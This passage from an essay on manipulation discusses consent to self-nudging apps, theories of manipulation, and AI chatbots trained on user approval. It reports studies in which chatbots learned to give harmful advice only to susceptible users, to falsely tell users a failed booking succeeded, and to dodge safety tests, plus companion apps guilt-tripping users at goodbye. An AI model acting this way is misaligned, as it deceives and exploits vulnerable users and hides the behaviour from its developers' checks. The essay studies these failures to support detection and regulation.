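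The covert-influence account easily explains why the app is innocent, because Mara knows what it does and why. She may forget the arrangement for weeks, and Bovens suspects that such tricks work best when people do forget, but she can easily remember it when the countdown arrives. An app that invented its deadlines would be harder to excuse, unless she had agreed to that as well.

Accounts based on reasons disagree here. Noggle's mistake account supports the app, since the countdown helps Mara do what she thinks best instead of tempting her away from it. By Klenk's conditions, the app still manipulates her because a countdown shows her no reason to save, although Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Gorin would say that the app's goal tracks her reasons but its method doesn't. But if she chose the method herself, it is hard to see what complaint she has left. Gibert's Reductive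 View gives the simplest explanation, which is that no wrong remains if Mara has waived whatever right the countdown would have infringed.

On the control view, the objection depends on whether she can stop the app. If she can switch it off in a second, she will do that on the first bad night, and the arrangement will be useless. If she can't switch it off at all, the app's owner has a power over her that she may come to regret. A delay would help. If cancelling took effect the following evening, she couldn't escape tonight's countdown on a whim, but she could still end the arrangement after thinking about it. The app would also have to stop once her cancellation took effect. Under Jongepier and Wieland's test, an app that would carry on without her consent treats her as a mere means even while she consents, just as the company in their example treated Frank.

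### What consent would have to cover

Mara agreed to a particular goal, and her consent doesn't cover any other. If the app starts sending countdowns that urge her to move her pension to a partner's fund, it is in the same position as the firm.

She also agreed to let the app use her tiredness. Suppose the app learns about her mother's care home from her searches, and finds that mentioning it works better than any clock. Even if she had told the app to use whatever works, she could hardly have had this in mind. It would be reasonable for the app to ask her, on a calm day, before using a new kind of weakness. Asking might make the method less effective, but people who want help with their own plans can decide whether to accept that.

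The request for consent must not itself be manipulative, since manipulation is widely thought to invalidate consent. A firm with a good predictive model could tailor the request as carefully as any other message. Suppose 20 in 100 people would agree to a plain request, and 60 would agree to one sent when they are exhausted. At least 40 of those 60 would agree only because of how and when the firm asked, so the firm couldn't cite their agreement to justify its next message.

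Benn and Lazar are wary of relying on individual consent even when nobody rigs the request. They think technology companies answer every objection by appealing to users' choices, and that many people agree to things online just to avoid spending their lives policing their own rights. This concern applies much less to Mara, who went looking for the app, than to someone who clicks "accept" to read a news article.

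A person's consent also covers only herself. The app learns from Mara's bad nights which countdowns work on tired people, and its owner could sell that knowledge to a firm that wants Tom's pension. Bovens raises a similar problem about a government elected on a promise to nudge everyone, because the minority who voted against it never agreed. His answer is that any watchful person must be able to unmask each nudge. Tom lacks this protection if his countdown looks like everyone else's.

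## AI systems that anticipate each user's response

Mara's savings app uses her tiredness because she asked it to. A chatbot could come to do the same without anyone asking it to, even the company that built it. Developers first train the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to give answers that people find useful. A chatbot can fit its reply to Mara using clues in what she has just written, stored information about her, or approaches that worked on earlier users who wrote the way she does.

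### What an assistant knows about its user

Suppose Mara writes to an AI assistant at one in the morning to ask whether she can put off this month's pension payment, and apologises twice for bothering it. The assistant has no record of her, but her message suggests that she is tired and worried, and it might give a shorter, gentler reply to anyone who wrote like this. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of adjustment "adaptation". One of its examples is a robot that turns to face whoever is speaking, which it can do without keeping a lasting model of the person.

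A user model is what an AI system has stored or inferred about the person using it. A system can develop one without anyone designing it. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues found that an openly available language model estimated its user's age, gender, education and social class during a conversation. The researchers could read these estimates from the model's internal activity, and when they altered the estimates, the model's answers changed.

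Many assistants also keep notes between conversations. When Mara comes back a week later, the software adds its notes about her to the language model's input. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes two more permanent methods. Developers can compress each user's history into a list of numbers, so that people with similar preferences get similar lists, or train a small add-on to the language model for each user.

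Gârbacea thinks developers should do much more to anticipate each user's response. She argues that training a model on average preferences is like making one size of shoe for everybody. An engineer fixing faulty code and a student learning to program need different explanations of the same thing, and a compromise serves neither well. She accepts that personalisation could make manipulation easier, but thinks the danger is manageable if the same safety limits apply to every user.

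Like any other data about a person, a user model doesn't by itself predict how Mara will respond to a particular reply, but an AI system can be trained to make that prediction.

### How training selects replies by their effect

Developers commonly pay people to compare a model's replies, then adjust the model to make the preferred replies more likely. Users provide a cheaper signal whenever they click a thumbs-up, carry on talking or pay for a subscription. If developers train on that signal, they reinforce whatever model behavior led users to do those things.

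Suppose users tell a chatbot about a bad plan, such as quitting a job in anger, and the chatbot can reply honestly or flatter them. Most users approve of the honest reply with probability 0.70 and the flattering one with probability 0.40. The other 2 in 100 approve of the honest reply with probability 0.50 and the flattering one with probability 0.90.

| How the chatbot replies | Average approval |
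|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.696 |
| With flattery to everyone | 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.410 |
| With flattery only to the 2 in 100 | 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.704 |

Training for approval pushes the chatbot towards the behaviour in the last row, if the conversation shows which kind of user it has. Average approval rises by only 0.008, so the developers might not notice the change, even though the 2 in 100 users get the opposite of the advice given to everyone else.

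During training, the chatbot tries different replies, and those that win approval from people who write like Mara become more likely. This process doesn't have to calculate the probability that she will approve of a reply. Alder's employee looked up the highest number and pressed send, whereas training does the equivalent of that lookup in advance and leaves only a tendency to say certain things to certain people. It may be impossible to tell from the outside whether the chatbot contains a forecast or only tendencies that match one. Mara gets the same reply either way, and if a friend's hunch counts as a predictive model, these tendencies should too.

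### Chatbots that learned to pick out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that this can happen in practice. The researchers started with a small Meta language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to users simulated by other language models, and these users rated each reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to give more replies like those the users had liked and fewer like those they had disliked.

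In one set of conversations, users talked to a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs again. When only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and to give everyone else sensible advice, relying on background information about each user's character. If the researchers described the same person as dependent on the therapist instead of independent, its advice could change from sensible to harmful. The chatbot learned to target users this way even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

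In another set, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but started trying to talk users out of the trip, for example by casting doubt on the weather. That is arguably worse for the user, because she would soon find out that she had no ticket but might never find out why she no longer wanted to go.

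Standard tests did not reveal the problem, because the chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same as the original model for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Even a developer who checked the chatbot on 100 random users would have a 13% chance of including none of the susceptible ones (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up as much as three quarters of it.

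The main limitation of Williams and colleagues' study is that all its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of these users reward harmful advice, so the results show what training does if such people exist, but not how many there are or how reliably a chatbot could recognise them. They also found that training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

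They point out that a chatbot generally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But it may know a great deal about a user. Storing users' personal information while training on their approval therefore creates a risk that neither practice creates alone.

### Evidence from real users

A similar problem appeared in a real product a few months later, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model far too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the reward that had limited flattery. It also said that stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general. Training on approval therefore probably contributed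 to sycophancy outside the laboratory, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that the model had learned to pick out susceptible people.

Later in 2025, Shomik Jain and colleagues studied the effect of personal context more directly in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave several models two weeks of real conversation history from each of 38 people. The models tended to agree with people more with this context, and the largest increases came with a condensed memory profile. But one kind of flattery, reflecting a person's political outlook, increased only when the models could infer that outlook accurately.

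In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort what a person believed, valued or did. Severe cases made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm. A company that trained a model on those ratings without correction would reward some replies that risk causing it.

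This work shows that approval is an unreliable reward, which is the assumption the simulations most depended on, but none of it shows that a chatbot in ordinary use has learned to find and exploit a small group of vulnerable people, as the chatbot in Williams's simulations did.

Other researchers give the system a hidden aim themselves. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from her. It adapts the manipulative assistant from Shen and colleagues' experiments and tests whether an interface that exposes the manipulation during the conversation can reduce changes in people's beliefs. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded approval and never told their chatbot to exploit anyone, so it is less clear who, if anyone, was manipulating the users.

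### Whether a system can manipulate without intending to

A chatbot's written reasoning may not settle whether it is manipulating the user, because that reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply. Williams and colleagues had one of their models write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it included a proposal to deceive her for her own benefit. If a person had written this in a diary, it would be good evidence of paternalistic manipulation. In this case, though, the training had also distorted the reasoning, so that it justified whatever the chatbot had been rewarded for saying.

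Some philosophers think intention doesn't matter, because manipulation is a kind of influence, not a state of mind. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Jessica Pepp and colleagues point out that this view can count far too many things as manipulation. They imagine Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks and mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and an unreasonable fear, but it isn't manipulating her.

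To exclude the mud, Pepp and colleagues propose the further condition that a behaviour is manipulation only if it happens partly because it tends to influence people in the relevant way. The mud would be on the pavement whether or not it frightened anyone, whereas an advertising algorithm shows a particular advertisement because of its chance of getting a click. Flattering replies learned through training on approval clearly meet the condition, since they became more common because they won approval. The condition isn't enough by itself. A doctor's calm voice also persists because it affects patients, so one still needs an account of which influences are bad.

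The opposite view is that manipulation requires intention and that chatbots have none. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so anyone who accepts their definition and doubts that machines have intentions must conclude that Williams's chatbot manipulated nobody. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) similarly argue that AI systems can't literally respect or disrespect anyone, because they aren't moral agents. But there are still norms about how such systems ought to be, and these give duties to the people who design and use them. If a chatbot ought not to exploit lonely people, for example, its developer has a duty to make sure that it doesn't.

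This view rightly keeps attention on the people responsible. Its weakness is that it implies there was no manipulation if nobody at the company intended or foresaw what the chatbot learned, even though the chatbot treated the user as a human con artist would have. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute an intention to an AI system, such as looking at the aims of its designer, its user or the product itself. Another is to look at the effects that someone could have foreseen, but the article acknowledges that this is closer to negligence than to intention.

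Sven Nyholm offers a compromise in the same collection as Pepp and colleagues, comparing machine manipulation to machine emotion. A robot may smile like a happy person without feeling anything, and it may similarly treat people in a "manipulation-like" way without the kind of agency a human manipulator has. He also thinks a machine can belong to a team of humans and machines that manipulates people, even if the machine does most of the work, because somebody designed it, watches how it performs and decides whether to keep using it.

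Pepp and colleagues prefer a concept of manipulation that applies literally to machines. They argue that such a concept would be more useful even if the ordinary one requires intention, partly because regulators can examine a system's influence more easily than anyone's inner states. They also consider an even looser view, on which calling a chatbot manipulative is like saying that a washing machine plays pranks. The description isn't literally true, but it may help people predict what the chatbot will do or criticise the company behind it.

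Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces his earlier term "carelessness" with "indifference" to describe a manipulator's lack of concern for revealing reasons. People had taken "careless" to mean lazy, but a manipulator may plan very carefully. A chatbot that gives whatever reply wins approval is indifferent in this sense whether or not it has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a variant based on the designer's carelessness instead. If a company tested its chatbot thoroughly, consulted outside experts and still missed the 2 in 100, the chatbot would be manipulative on Klenk's version but not on the variant.

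These views look less opposed once one separates what happened to the user from who is to blame for it. Pepp's and Klenk's accounts better explain why the user has a complaint, because her complaint doesn't seem to depend on whether the system had intentions. Blame does depend on what people knew, and nobody can blame a language model the way they would blame a con artist.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

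*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four things that definitions of manipulation tend to depend on, rather than choosing one definition. It then discusses how one could measure each in a machine.

The first is whether the system has an incentive to change people, meaning that changing them would increase its reward in training. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, because an untrained system that produced words at random could, with extraordinary luck, produce a perfect guilt trip.

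The second is intent. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends something if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some goal. They stress that this definition doesn't imply that the system is conscious or excuse its designers. One possible test is to change the situation so that the system's usual behaviour no longer influences people. If the system switches to other behaviour that does influence them, it was probably acting in order to influence them.

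When filtering removed the lies, Williams's booking chatbot found another way to avoid a thumbs-down, but only after more training. The adaptation came from the training process, which people had set up and were running, so on this test the best evidence of planning may be outside the chatbot itself.

The third is covertness, which is hard to measure by asking people what they noticed. They may be wrong about what the system is doing, and the question itself may lead them to say yes. The designers may not fully understand the system either. Klenk adds in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that someone must decide *what* has to be hidden. If it is enough that a person doesn't know how the influence was produced, then everything an AI writes without a label would count as manipulation.

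A natural test of whether a system harmed someone is whether she would have been better off if it had not acted. This is difficult to measure because people change all the time, often for the better, so researchers can't just compare how she is now with how she was before she started using the system. They have to estimate how she would have changed without it.

### One assistant in three uses

Suppose Mara has used the same assistant for two years. It has learned that she prefers explanations to statistics, worries most at night and lives alone. It predicts her responses equally well in three situations.

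In the first case, a doctor has told her that she has high blood pressure, and she asks the assistant what this means. Its developers rewarded it when patients could correctly explain their condition and their options a week later. It predicts that she would stop reading if it opened with the risk of a stroke, so it starts with what treatment does and then tells her about the risk.

In the second case, the company wants her to buy a subscription for $20 a month. A manager has noticed that people often upgrade after talking about something frightening, and has told the assistant to bring up the offer at those moments. When Mara says she is scared about her blood pressure, the assistant accurately reminds her that subscribers can talk for as long as they like.

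In the third, nobody has given the assistant such an instruction, but its training rewarded long conversations. When Mara says goodnight, it asks whether she is still worried about next week's test, and she stays for another half hour. Some companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, already do something similar. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reported that popular companion apps answered roughly 40% of goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. In the paper's experiments, these tactics could greatly increase how much people wrote after saying goodbye.

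| Who manipulates Mara, if manipulation… | Explaining the diagnosis | Selling the subscription | Keeping her talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs no intention | Nobody | The assistant and the company | The assistant |
| needs intention, which machines lack | Nobody | The company | Nobody |
| applies to machines only loosely | Nobody | The company and the assistant as a team | The assistant, in a manipulation-like way |
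| needs only indifference to her reasons | Nobody | The assistant and the company | The assistant, and the company if it was careless too |

On all four positions, the explanation of the diagnosis is not manipulative and the sale is, at least if fear is no reason to subscribe. The positions differ on the goodnight. The view that manipulation requires human intention has the most trouble with this case, because it implies that Mara would have been manipulated if a manager had written the question into the assistant's instructions, but that she isn't when training produces the same question.

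That view would become easier to accept once the company found out about the effect. Suppose its analysts see that lonely users stay longest after a question about their worries, and the company leaves the assistant as it is. The company has then chosen to keep the practice, which is close to having intended it from the start.

The assistant had an incentive to change Mara in every case, including the diagnosis, so an incentive alone doesn't separate the good use from the bad ones. It matters whether the assistant was rewarded for her understanding, for a sale or for the minutes she spent using it. The explanation was also slightly covert, since Mara probably didn't know why it began where it did, but this did her no harm. The sale cost her $20 a month, which she might think is a fair price. The lost half hour hardly matters on one night but could matter a great deal if it happens every night.

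Whether the assistant manipulates Mara when it explains her diagnosis depends on how it learned to explain it. If the developers had rewarded patients' approval, the assistant might have given Mara exactly the same explanation but told a more easily frightened patient that high blood pressure is nothing to worry about. On Klenk's account, it would then be indifferent to both patients' reasons, as Alder was when it sent an honest letter because that letter ranked highest. The other patient would have much more to complain about than Mara, whose explanation would be the same either way.

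### What the law forbids

The best-known legal ban on manipulation by AI is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

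Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It could cover a lender's chatbot that found people in extreme poverty and pushed them into ruinous loans. The list doesn't include tiredness, fear or loneliness, so Mara would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

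The word "purposefully" appears to require an intention. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, proposed interpreting the word through the incentives, intent and covertness of the AI system itself. It also warned against relying too heavily on covertness, since guilt trips can be open. The final law refers to a system's objective *or* its effect. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, a system can use manipulative techniques even if nobody intended it to, for example because it learned them from its training data or because they earned better human feedback. This reading comes close to the view that manipulation needs no intention, and it would cover what Williams's chatbots did.

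The requirement of significant harm excludes much more. Spending $20 on a subscription is unlikely to meet it. Keeping Mara up for half an hour wouldn't either, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that small losses can add up, as when people lose years to scrolling they didn't want to do. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument about a chatbot.

Neither rule forbids predicting how someone will respond. The AI Act does ban a few kinds of inference, such as assessing someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on her profile or personality, and, with some exceptions, using AI to infer people's emotions at work or school. A company that forecasts how Mara will respond to a sales pitch falls under neither ban, although data protection law may limit what information it can use.

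Other consumer law fills part of the gap. The EU already prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices and, unlike the AI Act, does not require significant harm. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design, unfair personalisation, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and interfaces that trick people into choices. These practices are much closer to Mara's second and third situations. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so for now the act gives Mara no protection.

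### What developers' own rules forbid

AI companies have written stricter rules for themselves, although outsiders can't enforce most of them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, even if no harm follows, and it may appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic treats that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong, which is more cautious than using the disclosure test to define manipulation.

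Under Claude's constitution, businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against their users' basic interests, for instance by having it create false urgency. Claude should also be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we go back to because they do us good and not because we feel compelled to.

OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Under the versions published in 2025, the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them psychologically, concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. It may write persuasive political material for a broad audience, but it may not exploit the particular characteristics of a person or group to manipulate their political views. Of all these rules, this last one comes closest to restricting prediction, but it restricts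 only one way of using predictions.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists capabilities that require extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The threshold is based on what a model could do, regardless of who directs it, and does not forbid any particular way of talking to a user.

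*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes how the laboratory's researchers test for this. They had more than 10,000 people in the US, the UK and India talk to a model about public policy, money or health, and measured how often it used manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The model used such techniques when told to, but using them more often didn't consistently make it more successful. A rule against manipulative techniques and a rule against harmful effects can therefore apply to different systems.

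| | Forbids the prediction? | Forbids the technique? | Forbids the concealment? | Depends on harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | Yes, if the other conditions hold | Only within a banned technique | Yes, significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No | Only exploiting the listed vulnerabilities | No | Yes, significant harm |
| Anthropic's constitution | No | Yes | It forbids deception and treats reluctance to disclose as a warning sign | No |
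| OpenAI's Model Spec | No, only some uses of it in politics | Yes | Yes, for relevant facts | No |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | No | No | No | Yes, severe harm, which calls for safeguards |

A company could follow the strictest of these rules in nearly every conversation and still have a chatbot like Williams's, because the violations would all affect a few people whom ordinary tests rarely include. To find these violations, the company could test its assistant as Williams and colleagues tested the therapist. Testers would send the same request many times, change only what the assistant knows about the user, and compare the replies. Many differences would be harmless, such as a simpler explanation for someone new to a subject. But if the assistant warns an independent user about a bad plan and encourages a dependent one to go ahead, the company has found a problem it can fix without deciding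 whether the assistant intended anything.
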